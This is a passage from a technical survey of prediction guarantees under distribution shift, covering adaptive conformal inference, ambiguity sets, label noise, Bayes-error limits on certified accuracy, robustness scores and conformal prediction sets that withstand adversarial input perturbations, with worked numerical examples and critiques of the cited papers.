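| DRO | Lévy-Prokhorov | 96.7% | 98.0% | 10.7 | 34% |

The marginal method from Aolaritei and colleagues met its target with an average coverage of 90.7%, but about a quarter of the calibration sets gave coverage below 90%. No calibration set did so with the calibration-conditional version, but its median prediction set had 6.8 labels instead of 2.5.

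Part of that increase is avoidable, because the method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which raises the quantile level to 95.4% here. The exact binomial calculation would give the same guarantee at about 93.1%, presumably with smaller sets.

DRO does badly on this task because the score is 1 minus a probability. The correct label's score is often close to 1, so adding even a small radius can push the threshold above 1. For the turning vehicles, the score is a distance with no upper limit, and the prediction set is a circle that can grow gradually. The Lévy-Prokhorov version of DRO averaged 94.1% coverage there with a circle of radius 33.1 metres, and 99.9% of calibration sets gave at least 90% coverage. The conformal version, again with Hoeffding's inequality, needed a circle of radius 36.7 metres.

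None of the allowances was enough for the heavier corruptions. Under Gaussian noise, the average coverage of split conformal prediction fell from 87% at the lowest severity to 50% at the highest. The calibration-conditional Lévy-Prokhorov method met its target for all three corruptions only at the two mildest levels.

Long and colleagues also chose the Lévy-Prokhorov allowance so that the marginal method would reach 90% coverage at the mildest level, which required labelled photographs with the same corruption. The experiment therefore shows how the methods perform when the allowance roughly fits the shift, but a user facing an unknown shift has no such photographs for tuning the allowance.

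### Updating the threshold over time

If correct answers arrive after each prediction, the threshold can follow the shift without an ambiguity set. Gibbs and Candès proposed such a method in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. It keeps a working error level a, uses the 1 − a quantile of past scores as the threshold, and updates a after each case:

new a = old a + γ × (α − miss)

Here α is the error target, γ is a step size, and "miss" is 1 if the prediction set excludes the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers a by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001, which makes them smaller.

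The guarantee follows from the limits on *a*. When *a* is 0 or below, the prediction set contains every label, so a miss is impossible and *a* can only rise. When *a* is 1 or above, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and *a* can only fall. With these settings, *a* therefore stays between −0.009 and 1.001.

Every miss beyond 10% of the cases lowers a by a net 0.01. If a starts at 0.10, it can fall by at most 0.109, so there are at most 10.9 excess misses. After 10,000 cases, the error rate is therefore at most about 10.1%. The same argument in the other direction gives a minimum of about 9.1%. In general, the bound on the gap between the error rate and the target after T cases is proportional to 1/(γT).

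The proof makes no assumption about the data, so it holds even if an adversary chooses each case after seeing all the earlier thresholds. The guarantee covers the worst-case sequence, but it bounds only the average error over time, not the error on any particular day. After a long easy period, a could be close to 1, and the method could then miss more than 100 cases in a row before the sets contained every label.

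Useless predictions can also satisfy the long-run guarantee. A method that ignores the data and repeatedly outputs the set of all labels nine times, then the empty set once, has an error rate of exactly 10%. Adaptive conformal inference can behave this way too. If each new score is higher than all earlier ones, any prediction set whose threshold is based on past scores misses the true label. The method then reaches its 10% target by alternating between one miss and about nine sets that contain every label. The guarantee is therefore only useful alongside evidence that the sets are small and the misses are spread out.

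A larger step size γ speeds up the response to a shift but makes the sizes of the prediction sets fluctuate more. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) points out that the best value depends on the degree of shift, which users can't be expected to know. Gibbs and Candès (2024) addressed this by running several step sizes in parallel. Their method also controls coverage within every time window of a given width, but it needs smoothness assumptions and biases the long-run coverage.

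The original method also requires feedback after each prediction on whether the set contained the correct answer, and updating the past scores requires the answer itself. Yang and colleagues study the case where the answer is revealed only if it was in the set. For example, a doctor might confirm a diagnosis from a suggested list but record nothing if the right one is missing. Their method chooses among a fixed list of thresholds according to past losses, with a penalty for large sets. It can still use a miss as feedback, because every stricter threshold would have missed too. Yang and colleagues prove that the error rate exceeds the target by at most the average regret plus a term that shrinks to zero over time. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best single threshold in hindsight.

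### Choosing the size of the ambiguity set

When correct answers don't arrive in time, users need an ambiguity set and have to choose its size. Long and colleagues suggest using prior knowledge or extra validation data, or trying several sizes to see how quickly the prediction sets grow. Cauchois and colleagues estimate the size of the expected shift from data, which helps only if future shifts resemble the ones used for the estimate. Long and colleagues describe how to account for the error in such an estimate within the guarantee as an open problem.

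Underestimating the size of the shift has a predictable effect under the Lévy-Prokhorov model. In the example with evenly spread scores, a threshold of 0.95 gave 90% worst-case coverage when 3% of the scores could move anywhere. If 8% of them can, worst-case coverage falls to 0.93 − 0.08 = 85%. Each additional percentage point of scores that can move anywhere lowers it by one more point.

For Wasserstein DRO, Li and colleagues bound the loss in the new setting itself, instead of the worst loss over the set. Their bound limits the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond what the best model for the new setting would have:

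excess loss ≤ L × (distance from the ambiguity set to the new distribution) + penalty for robustness + remainder

Suppose the new distribution is a type-1 distance of 0.3 from the old one and L is 1. With a radius of zero, meaning no robustness, the first term is 0.3. A radius of 0.1 lowers it to 0.2, and a radius of 0.3 lowers it to zero. The penalty grows with the radius, so raising it above 0.3 only makes the bound worse. The remainder, which includes sampling error, doesn't depend on the radius. Earlier bounds always got worse as the radius grew, so they gave no reason to choose a radius above zero.

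The best radius under this bound depends on the distance to the new distribution, which the user doesn't know. Li and colleagues therefore compare DRO with robust satisficing, which starts from an acceptable loss instead of a radius. It minimises how fast the loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the data. They find that DRO is better when the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can be better when the user knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, as might a company that expects demand to rise but doesn't know by how much.

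Data from several sources can replace the radius. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, build a separate prediction set from each source and return their union. If three hospitals' calibration data give {A}, {A, B} and {C} for a patient, the final set is {A, B, C}. Each hospital's set has at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer for a patient from that hospital, and the union contains all three sets. The guarantee therefore holds for each hospital and any mixture of them, even if nobody knows which hospital the patient came from.

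The union can be large when the sources disagree. Yang and Jin reduce its size by training a shared score for the union, and report sets that are often close in size to those for a single source. But the guarantee doesn't cover a fourth hospital whose patients differ from every mixture of the first three.

### What unlabelled data can show

Inputs from the new setting are often available long before their labels. They can be used to detect that night photographs have become more common and to estimate the likelihood ratios for reweighting, but not to tell whether the correct answers have changed. If a new hospital uses a stricter definition of a disease, its scans may look exactly like the old ones even though many of the labels differ.

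Unlabelled data can therefore give a lower limit on the size of a shift but not an upper one. If turning the old distribution of inputs into the new one requires moving 5% of the probability, the joint distribution of inputs and answers must have shifted by at least 5%, and could have shifted by much more. Any upper limit requires an assumption about how the answers depend on the inputs.

*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) analyses one such assumption. In its linear model, a shift can change the inputs but not the direct effect of each input on the answer. A hidden factor may influence both the inputs and the answer. Under this assumption, unlabelled inputs from the new setting are enough to bound the shift.

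Even then, the training data may not determine how much harm the shift can do. Suppose the average of one blood measurement differs between the training hospitals, while another measurement has the same distribution in all of them. Comparing the hospitals shows how the outcome responds to shifts in the first measurement. The second may be correlated with the outcome only because of the hidden factor. If the second measurement shifts at a new hospital, several models that fit the training data equally well predict different errors there.

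Kostin and colleagues consider an algorithm's worst-case error over all models consistent with the training data and all allowed shifts. The lowest such error that any algorithm can achieve is the best guarantee possible from those data. They prove that existing robust methods fall short of this guarantee when the training data do not determine a single model. In tests on gene expression data, the gap between those methods' error and the lowest achievable error grew as more of the test data came from unseen environments.

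A few labeled cases from the new setting can make the ambiguity set unnecessary. Here too, 90% coverage with 95% confidence requires at least 29 independent cases, but no assumption about how the new setting differs from the old one. The prediction sets may be large with so few cases, and the guarantee lasts only until the data shift again.

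## What noisy, ambiguous and scarce data do to each guarantee

Suppose 70% of experts would label a scan "benign" and 30% would label it "malignant", and similar scans turn out to be benign or malignant in the same proportions. The best single answer is "benign", which is wrong 30% of the time. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so it remains even if a certificate proves that the answer is stable.

A prediction set can contain both labels. It then always covers the right diagnosis, but it leaves the doctor to choose.

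Whether the threshold lets both labels into the prediction set depends on who labels the calibration scans. Suppose that experts split 70/30 between "benign" and "malignant" on every scan a clinic sees, and that the model gives the two labels matching probabilities. If one randomly chosen expert labels each calibration scan, about 30% of the labels are "malignant", with a score of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The threshold for 90% coverage is then 0.70, and every set contains both labels. If the clinic records the majority vote instead, every calibration label is "benign", the threshold is 0.30, and every set contains only "benign". These sets always contain the majority's label, but they contain a randomly chosen expert's label only 70% of the time. The coverage guarantee is valid in both cases, but it applies to a single expert's label in the first and to the majority's label in the second.

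### How ambiguity limits certified accuracy

The Bayes error is the lowest expected error that any classifier can achieve on a distribution. If 20% of scans have labels split 70/30 between two classes and the rest have unambiguous labels, the Bayes error is 0.2 × 30% = 6%. No classifier can have an expected accuracy above 94% on this distribution, so expected certified accuracy can't exceed 94% either.

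In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) argue that the ceiling is usually much lower. Under the stricter of their two definitions of robustness, a classifier's prediction must match every label that any input in the perturbation set could have. An input with two possible labels always fails, however rare the second label is, so the ceiling in the example drops to 80%. It drops further if some unambiguous scans have ambiguous neighbours.

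The strict definition is too demanding for most real tasks because it treats a 99.9/0.1 split like a 50/50 one. Zhang and Sun report that when people relabelled CIFAR-10, they disagreed on more than a third of the images. If every disagreement counted, strict accuracy could not reach 67%. On a synthetic dataset of two overlapping crescents, certified accuracy fell from 84.24% under the usual definition to almost zero under the strict one, because with enough test points, nearly every neighbourhood contained a point of the other class.

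The usual definition, which also underlies robust error, compares the model's answer on an altered input with the label of the original. Under this definition, the ceiling in the example is 94%, provided no alteration turns one kind of scan into another. If one can, no model can give the right answer under every alteration of two nearby inputs with different labels, even when neither label is ambiguous.

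Zhang and Sun estimate this second effect by blurring the data. They spread each input's probability evenly over its perturbation set and find the best classifier for the blurred distribution. Blurring can't reduce the Bayes error, which rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on one synthetic dataset and from 5.39% to 9.66% on another. They then count as failures all inputs that this classifier misclassifies or that lie within the perturbation radius of its decision boundary. For CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, this gives a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy. The best published result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%.

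The 67.49% is not a proven ceiling, because the calculation gives the robust error of one classifier and another may do better. In a simple example, points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only a central stripe of width 0.15 is positive, and an adversary can move each point by up to 0.1. The best classifier for the blurred data has its boundaries at the edges of the stripe. The calculation counts the 35% of points within 0.1 of an edge as failures, so it gives a ceiling of 65%. But a classifier that always answers "negative" is right on 85% of points, even after the adversary moves them, because its answer never changes.

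The CIFAR-10 estimate also relies on kernel density estimation, which builds a smooth distribution from the sample. This method is unreliable for images with 3,072 values each, and the smoothing can itself make classes overlap. The estimate seems too low, because Bartoldson and colleagues' network kept 74% accuracy under attack, probably against changes four times as large. The attacks may have missed some damaging changes, but they would have had to miss many for the true figure to be below 67.49%.

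Zhang and Sun estimate the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images at between 3.1% and 5.2%, so if ambiguous labels were the only obstacle, certified accuracy could reach about 95%. Most of the gap between that figure and the accuracy of today's certified networks must have other causes. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the analysis to guarantees that tolerate a few bad perturbations. This tolerance can help with inputs near a decision boundary, but a single answer to the 70/30 scan still can't be right more than 70% of the time.

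### Wrong labels in the calibration set

Labels can also be wrong without being ambiguous, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button. Such errors don't affect a certificate, but they distort measured accuracy. If a classifier has a true error of 2% and 5% of the test labels are random mistakes, its measured error is about 7%. An error bound computed from these labels still holds for the true error but is much too high.

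Random labeling mistakes have a similar effect on conformal prediction. The model usually gives a randomly chosen label a low probability, so the label gets a high score. A few such scores raise the threshold, so the prediction sets cover the correct label more often than intended. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds this outcome typical and argues that users can safely calibrate on noisy labels, except in a few cases involving adversarial noise.

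The extra coverage can make the sets much larger. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a simple noise model in which each label is replaced, with probability β, by a random one of the k possible labels. A random label falls in a prediction set with a probability equal to the set's share of all labels. Therefore

coverage of recorded labels = (1 − β) × coverage of correct labels + β × (average set size / k)

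Suppose there are 100 possible labels, 5% of examples have their label replaced with a random one, and the prediction sets contain two labels on average. If the sets cover 90% of the recorded labels, they cover (0.90 − 0.001)/0.95 = 94.6% of the correct ones. If 20% of examples have their label replaced, even a perfect classifier can cover only 80% of the recorded labels by including the correct label in each set. To cover 90%, its sets must also include half of the random labels, which requires 50 labels per set on average.

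Users who know β can correct for this. They observe the coverage of the recorded labels and the average set size at each threshold, solve the equation for the coverage of correct labels, and choose the lowest threshold at which it reaches 90%. In the first example, sets of about two labels then need to cover only 0.95 × 90% + 0.1% = 85.6% of the recorded labels. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction* attributes this approach to Penso and colleagues. The noise level is known under local differential privacy, where people randomise their own labels before sharing them. In other settings, someone has to estimate it, usually by carefully relabelling a sample.

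Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, instead use the noise level to estimate the score each calibration case would have had with its correct label. On several medical imaging datasets, they report achieving the required coverage with much smaller prediction sets than earlier methods.

The correction must also allow for sampling error. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) finds that existing finite-sample guarantees are ineffective when there are many classes, and derives one for a different notion of coverage. In its experiments, noise-corrected methods reached the target coverage even with no allowance for sampling error. According to the paper, this suggests that the proven allowances are far too cautious, but dropping them gives up the guarantee.

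These corrections assume that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the correct label. But annotators make more mistakes on difficult photographs, often the same ones the model is likely to misclassify. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) analyses label errors of any kind and shows that they can lower coverage as well as raise it.

For example, suppose a model is confidently wrong on 15% of photographs, and the annotators make the same mistake on two-thirds of those. The recorded label then has a high score in only 5% of cases, so a 90% threshold excludes labels with high scores. The sets miss the correct label on all 15%, and coverage is 85%. The risk is greatest when annotators see the model's suggestion before choosing a label, or when another model supplies the labels. Advice to trust noisy labels is therefore sound for random mistakes but not for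 errors the model shares.

### Measurement error as a set or a distribution

Inputs contain errors too. Suppose a hospital treats patients whose temperature is above 38.0°C, and a thermometer reads 38.2°C. If the manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.3°C, the true temperature lies between 37.9°C and 38.5°C. This range is a perturbation set, and it includes temperatures on both sides of the limit, so the decision to treat cannot be certified.

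If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15 degrees, and all nearby temperatures were equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 9% chance that the true temperature is below 38.0°C. The hospital can weigh that chance against the harm of an unnecessary treatment.

The difference grows with the number of measurements. If a model adds up ten such readings, the set allows a total error of 3 degrees. Independent normal errors partly cancel out, so their total stays within 0.93 degrees 95% of the time. This tighter bound depends on the assumption of independence. If all ten readings come from the same badly adjusted thermometer, the errors are equal and the 95% bound rises to 2.94 degrees, almost the 3 degrees that the set allows.

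Label errors can also be modeled with either a set or a distribution. *From Data to Uncertainty Sets* (Bertsimas and Boucher, 2025) mentions earlier work that uses a set. For example, the set might allow any 50 of 1,000 labels to be wrong, which covers an adversary who corrupts the most damaging 50. The equation above instead treats the errors as random and describes them with a distribution.

The choice between these two models can determine whether correcting a conformal threshold makes the prediction sets larger or smaller than ordinary calibration would. If at most 5% of labels are wrong and nothing else is known about the errors, every set that contains a wrong label could be missing the correct one. The user must then cover 95% of the recorded labels to guarantee covering 90% of the correct ones. If 5% of labels are instead replaced at random, covering 85.6% of the recorded labels is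 enough.

### Prediction sets for robust decisions

Robust optimisation chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of possible outcomes. The set often comes from judgement or a convenient formula. Conformal prediction can instead use data to construct a set that contains the actual outcome with a known probability.

Bertsimas and Boucher point out that a constraint that holds in expectation may often fail in practice. For example, a power company with exactly enough capacity for average demand would fall short about half the time if demand is equally likely to be above or below average.

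Suppose a hospital stocks blood for the next day, and a conformal interval with 90% coverage puts demand between 80 and 122 units. Each unused unit adds 1 to the loss, and each missing unit adds 5. If the hospital stocks 115 units, the largest loss over the interval is 35, which occurs both when demand is 80 and 35 units go unused and when demand is 122 and seven units are missing. Any other stock level would make the largest loss higher. Demand falls inside the interval with a probability of at least 90%, so the probability that the loss is at most 35 is also at least 90%.

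This guarantee is marginal, like the interval's, and it doesn't limit the average loss. If demand reaches 150 on a day outside the interval, the loss is 175. To protect against such days, a hospital needs a higher coverage level or a bound on the loss itself.

When a decision depends on several uncertain quantities, the shape of the set matters as well as its coverage. Suppose a company forecasts demand in two cities and supplies both from one warehouse, so that only the total error matters. A square set that allows an error of up to 5 in each city has an area of 100 and allows a total error of 10. A long, narrow set that limits the total error to 5 but allows the difference between the two errors to reach 40 has an area of 400. The narrow set is four times as large, but its worst-case total error is half as large because the set is long only in the direction where the errors cancel.

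Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, learn such shapes from data. Each set has flat sides. They use one dataset to choose the directions of the sides by minimising the worst-case loss of the resulting decisions, then use a second, independent dataset to set the size by ordinary split conformal prediction.

In their experiments, sets built with the second step covered close to the targeted 90% of outcomes, while coverage could fall below the target without that step. These sets also had worst-case losses competitive with, or lower than, those of the other valid methods. Methods that minimised volume often produced smaller sets but did not consistently reduce the loss, as in the example with two cities.

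The best shape is hard to compute. Within 30 minutes, an exact solver proved its answer optimal in 50 of 80 runs on a building energy-efficiency task, but in only 3 of 20 runs on a task with a linear loss. Chen and colleagues used an approximate method for the rest. The approximation doesn't weaken the coverage guarantee, which relies only on the second dataset, but it may lead to worse decisions.

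Dividing the data between the two steps involves a similar tradeoff. The theory favours giving more cases to the first step, because errors in the shape shrink more slowly than errors in the size. But in the experiments, leaving too few cases for the second step made the size unstable and could lower coverage below the target.

Bertsimas and Boucher build a set containing every outcome whose loss, measured against the model's prediction, is at most a chosen limit. A conformal set that uses the loss as its score has the same form, but they derive the limit from other probability bounds, which are tighter if the components of the outcome are independent given the input. In synthetic tests, their sets had radii up to ten times smaller than those of other approaches with the same guarantee.

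They also calculate that a method from 2023 needs at least 240,000 validation cases to guarantee that a constraint holds 90% of the time. That method uses a bound that covers a family of possible sets at once. If the set's shape is fixed before calibration, split conformal prediction needs nine exchangeable cases for a marginal guarantee at the same level, though the resulting set could be very large.

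### How much uncertainty a prediction can withstand

Even nine cases can be a lot to set aside when data are scarce. If a clinic uses all 50 of its labelled cases for testing, it has none left for training, and even a result of no errors would show only that the expected error is below 5.8%, with 95% confidence. Clinics in this position often look for a score that at least indicates which predictions to distrust.

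Uncertainty quantification estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A common method trains several models on resampled versions of the data, then measures how uncertain each model's predictions are and how much they differ between models. This estimate becomes unreliable when data are scarce. If a dataset of 50 patients includes no one under 25, neither will any resampled version, and the models' predictions for young patients may be similar only because none of the models was trained on any.

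Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, measure how much epistemic uncertainty a prediction could withstand before it changed, without estimating how much uncertainty there actually is. Their method applies to generative classifiers, which estimate a joint probability for every combination of class and features (the recorded facts about a case).

For a given ε, the method's ambiguity set contains every mixture of the model's distribution, with weight 1 − ε, and any other distribution, with weight ε. A prediction is robust at ε if every distribution in the set gives the same most probable class. The global robustness score is the smallest ε at which the prediction is no longer robust.

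To change a prediction with as little weight as possible, an adversary puts all of it on the observed features combined with the second most probable class. Let D be the gap between the two largest joint probabilities for these features. Mixing shrinks the gap to (1 − ε) × D, and the adversary adds ε to the second class. The two classes tie when (1 − ε) × D = ε, so

global score = D / (1 + D)

The table compares two patients in a problem with two classes.

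| | Patient with common features | Patient with rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability of the predicted class | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Joint probability of the other class | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Model's confidence | 75% | 75% |
| D | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Global score | 0.038 | 0.004 |

Suppose the model obtained these probabilities by counting 1,000 earlier patients. Among those with the common features, it found 60 in one class and 20 in the other. Adding 40 patients with the same features to the second class would create a tie, and they would make up 40/1,040, or 3.8%, of the enlarged dataset. For the rare features, the counts are 6 and 2, so four more patients, 0.4% of the enlarged dataset, would be enough. The model is equally confident in both predictions, but the second is based on a tenth as many patients.

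The global score can give too much weight to how common the features are. If two joint probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20, the model's confidence is 60%, but the score is 0.10/1.10 = 0.091. If they are 0.06 and 0, the confidence is 100% and the score is 0.057. The first prediction therefore scores higher, although under the model it has a 40% chance of being wrong.

Detavernier and De Bock also define a local score, which depends on the type of classifier. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the probability of a class by the probability of each feature within that class, as if the features were independent. The local score changes each of these probabilities separately, so every distribution in the ambiguity set is still a naive Bayes model.

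Suppose a model uses two features to predict which of two equally common classes a patient belongs to. For one patient, each feature value has a probability of 0.8 in the predicted class and 0.4 in the other. For a second patient with rarer values, these probabilities are 0.08 and 0.04. The model is 80% confident in both predictions. The global score falls from 0.19 for the first patient to 0.0024 for the second, a factor of about 80. The local score falls from 0.20 to 0.036, a factor of less than six.

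### Tests with little data and corrupted features

Detavernier and De Bock first tested both scores on artificial data with three classes and four features. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 cases, some of them from shifted distributions, with 100 training sets for each combination of size and shift. They then ranked 1,000 test predictions by each score and measured the accuracy of the highest-ranked ones. The uncertainty scores performed worse as the training sets shrank or the shift grew, while the robustness scores performed considerably worse only when the training sets were smallest and the shift was largest.

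Artificial data may suit one method by chance, so Detavernier and De Bock (2026) repeated the comparison in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* with 14 public datasets on subjects such as credit, heart disease and student grades. They removed continuous features, used at most 3,000 cases per dataset, and kept 40% of the cases for testing unless a dataset came with its own test set. They compared six uncertainty scores with the two robustness scores.

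Their measure is the average accuracy as the least reliable predictions are removed one at a time. If one of four predictions is wrong, a score that ranks it least reliable gives accuracies of 75%, 100%, 100% and 100%, averaging 94%. A score that ranks it most reliable gives 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%, averaging 48%.

For naive Bayes with the ordinary training data, the local score was the best of the eight on 6 of the 14 datasets. To create more epistemic uncertainty, Detavernier and De Bock then trained on only 50 cases and gave each feature value in those cases a 20% chance of being replaced by a different random value. When they averaged the results over seven random draws of the data, the local score was best on 9 of the 14 datasets. For generative forests, a more complex classifier related to random forests, it was best on 7 of the 14 with the ordinary training data.

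Counting first places favours the local score, because the six uncertainty scores are similar and split the remaining wins. Comparing the local score directly with one strong uncertainty score, the average entropy of ten resampled models, avoids this problem. For naive Bayes, the uncertainty score beats the local score on 8 of the 14 datasets with the ordinary training data, but the local score wins on 10 with 50 corrupted cases. This change supports the main claim that robustness scores are relatively more useful when epistemic uncertainty is high, but it doesn't support a general preference for them.

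The global score did worse, possibly because it favors common features. On a dataset of heart scans, its average accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 95.1% for the best uncertainty score. The local score reached only 89.2% on the same data, which shows how much the right choice depends on the dataset. Both studies used simple classifiers with a limited number of feature values, so they don't show how the scores would perform on photographs or text.

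### Combining the two rankings

If the two kinds of score detect different problems, combining them should work better than using either alone. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, rank the predictions by each score and take a weighted average of the two ranks, choosing the weight on the training data. They conclude that the combination outperforms either score alone. The 2026 paper adds a correction against overfitting the weight, includes generative forests, and reports that the combination performs best in most cases.

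That claim counts ties as wins. The table separates the two, using the 2026 paper's average accuracies for the 14 datasets with ordinary training data.

| Classifier and robustness score | Combination beats both components | Ties with the better one | Does worse than the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, local | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Naive Bayes, global | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Generative forests, local | 2 | 9 | 3 |
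| Generative forests, global | 1 | 9 | 4 |

The combination beats both components in 15 of 56 comparisons and does worse than the better one in another 15. Most ties occur because the chosen weight is 0 or 1, so the combination copies one of the rankings. For generative forests, this happens in 23 of 28 cases. Copying the better ranking is still useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which one is better, but it isn't evidence that the two scores contain complementary information.

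The results for naive Bayes with the global score are better evidence. The combination won on 8 of 14 datasets, although the global score alone was usually weak. The 2025 results, with a different uncertainty score, also show 8 strict wins for the global score and 4 for the local one. Most of these gains are below one percentage point. The two papers use largely the same datasets, so the second result isn't independent confirmation.

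None of these scores guarantees an error rate. A global score of 0.038 means that the predicted class stays the most probable one under every distribution in an ambiguity set. This is a worst-case guarantee about the model's distribution rather than its input. Even if the true distribution is in the set, the most probable class can be wrong, as it is for 30% of scans like the one that divided the experts.

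To get an error guarantee, a clinic could accept only predictions that score above a cutoff and count the errors among accepted cases with known labels. If it fixes the cutoff in advance and finds no errors in 59 independent accepted cases, it can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted predictions are wrong. Ranking the predictions better lets the clinic accept more of them at a given error rate, but it doesn't reduce the number of labelled cases needed for the guarantee.

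## Guarantees that hold on average and under attack

Most of the error guarantees so far assume that nobody alters new cases on purpose. An attacker who changes photographs after calibration breaks exchangeability, so prediction sets with 90% coverage on ordinary photographs may miss the right label much more than 10% of the time. A certificate holds against such changes but gives no error rate. A combined guarantee averages over clean (unaltered) inputs and takes the worst case over the changes to each one, as robust error does. The methods below choose a threshold that keeps this average worst-case error under a target α, rather than measuring it for a finished model.

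### Why the order of average and maximum matters

Suppose half of a classifier's photographs show daylight scenes and half show night scenes. The classifier gets all of them right, but it errs if someone brightens a daylight photograph or darkens a night one. An attacker who must apply the same change to every photograph, for instance by putting a filter on the camera, can cause a 50% error rate. An attacker who sees each photograph first can choose the damaging change for each one and cause a 100% error rate.

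In general, if δ is the change,

max over δ of E[ L(x + δ) ] ≤ E[ max over δ of L(x + δ) ]

The second attacker can do at least as much harm as the first, because he can always choose the same change for every input. A bound on the right-hand side therefore applies to both attackers, while a bound on the left-hand side applies only to the first.

Methods that add random noise to the input average over that noise as well as over inputs, and the guarantee depends on whether the average over noise is taken before or after the worst case. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model and the clean input but must choose the change before the system draws its noise. Their guarantee averages over the noise first, then takes the worst change, then averages over inputs. It does not cover an attacker who can see the noise and choose a change that works against that particular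 draw. It also does not cover an attacker who decides which inputs arrive, because the clean inputs must come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

In their work on conformal risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a direct way to meet the combined guarantee. Their method, robust conformal risk control, replaces the loss on each calibration case with the largest loss over its perturbation set, then applies the usual rule for setting the threshold. The largest loss is hard to find. An attack may miss it, which would make the threshold too lenient, and a certified upper bound can take thousands of model runs per case.

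### Prediction sets that withstand attack

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) combines split conformal prediction with randomised smoothing. The method averages each label's score over many noisy copies of the input. If the original score lies between 0 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, then Φ⁻¹ of the average score can rise by at most ε/σ when an attacker moves the input by an ℓ2 distance of ε or less. The method computes the threshold from clean calibration cases on this transformed scale and raises it by ε/σ. If the correct label's score is at or below the original threshold on the clean photograph, it is at or below the raised threshold on every altered version within that distance. The prediction sets therefore keep at least 90% coverage against any such attack.

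Suppose the score is 1 minus the label's probability, the clean threshold is 0.80 and σ is 0.5. For changes of size 0.14, the threshold rises from Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.84 to 1.12, which corresponds to a score of 0.87. The average probability a label needs to enter the set therefore falls from 0.20 to 0.13. For changes of size 0.25, it falls to 0.09. If the earlier photograph's probabilities of 0.55 for "fox", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.10 for "cat" are averages over noisy copies, "cat" joins the set for changes of size 0.25.

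The sets also grow for unaltered photographs, because the method can't distinguish them from altered ones. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) estimates the extra coverage by multiplying the increase in the threshold by the density of the scores near it. With an increase of 0.28 and a density of 0.2, sets built for 90% coverage would cover about 95.6% of unaltered photographs.

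Yan and colleagues also found a gap in the proof. It concerns the exact average over all possible noise, but a working system estimates that average from a sample, and the original method made no allowance for the sampling error. They repaired the proof by treating the estimate itself as the score. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the estimates for the clean and altered inputs can lie from their exact averages. With N noisy copies and a failure probability of β for each estimate, the allowance is

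b = √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

With 1,000 copies and β at 0.1%, b is about 0.06. The method adds b once before correcting for the attack and once after, and lowers the error target by 2β. In the example, the score limit rises from 0.87 to 0.97, so the set now includes a label with a probability of 0.03. If the calibrated threshold were 0.90 instead of 0.80, the limit would exceed 1 and the set would include every label.

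In the experiments, the repaired method by itself also returned all labels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Yan and colleagues therefore proposed two remedies that change the underlying score. The first needs no retraining. It replaces each score with its rank and then stretches the scale so that fewer scores lie near the threshold. This preserves the order of the scores, so ordinary conformal sets stay the same, but raising the threshold now lets in fewer labels. The second remedy takes the size of the robust sets into account when training the model. Yan and colleagues report sets up to 4.36, 5.46 and 16.9 times smaller on the three benchmarks. Measured against full label sets, that means about 2.3 labels out of 10, 18 out of 100 and 59 out of 1,000. A set of two or three labels could help a user, but a list of 59 is hard to act on.

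*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) bounds scores with network verifiers instead of smoothing. The verifiers compute how far a score can move within the perturbation set. This method works for any distance the verifier supports and needs no noise level, but it works only on networks small enough for the verifier to handle. The same paper describes a relaxed method by Ghosh and colleagues from 2023, which covers only a chosen proportion of random perturbations.

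*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes two ways to account for the worst case. A test-time method keeps the clean threshold and includes a label if its score could fall below that threshold for some input near the one received. A calibration-time method computes the worst-case score of each calibration case and sets the threshold from those scores. Both give the same coverage guarantee, but the calibration-time method computes its bounds once instead of for every new input. An earlier paper, *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), covers sparse data as well as images, using smoothing that randomly flips binary features.

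*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the sampling to one noisy copy per input. In its tests on CIFAR-10, ordinary conformal sets lost their coverage under attack. Smoothed scores and scores computed from a single noisy copy were less affected even without a correction, and the corrected sets kept their coverage.

### Correcting the error target for an attack

The one-sample method corrects the error target instead of each score. It adds one random draw of noise to every calibration input and every new input. The noisy inputs are still exchangeable, so ordinary calibration bounds the error on new clean inputs. The smoothing bound then limits how much an attacker can raise it. If an input has error probability p under the noise, a change of size r raises it to at most

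Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ )

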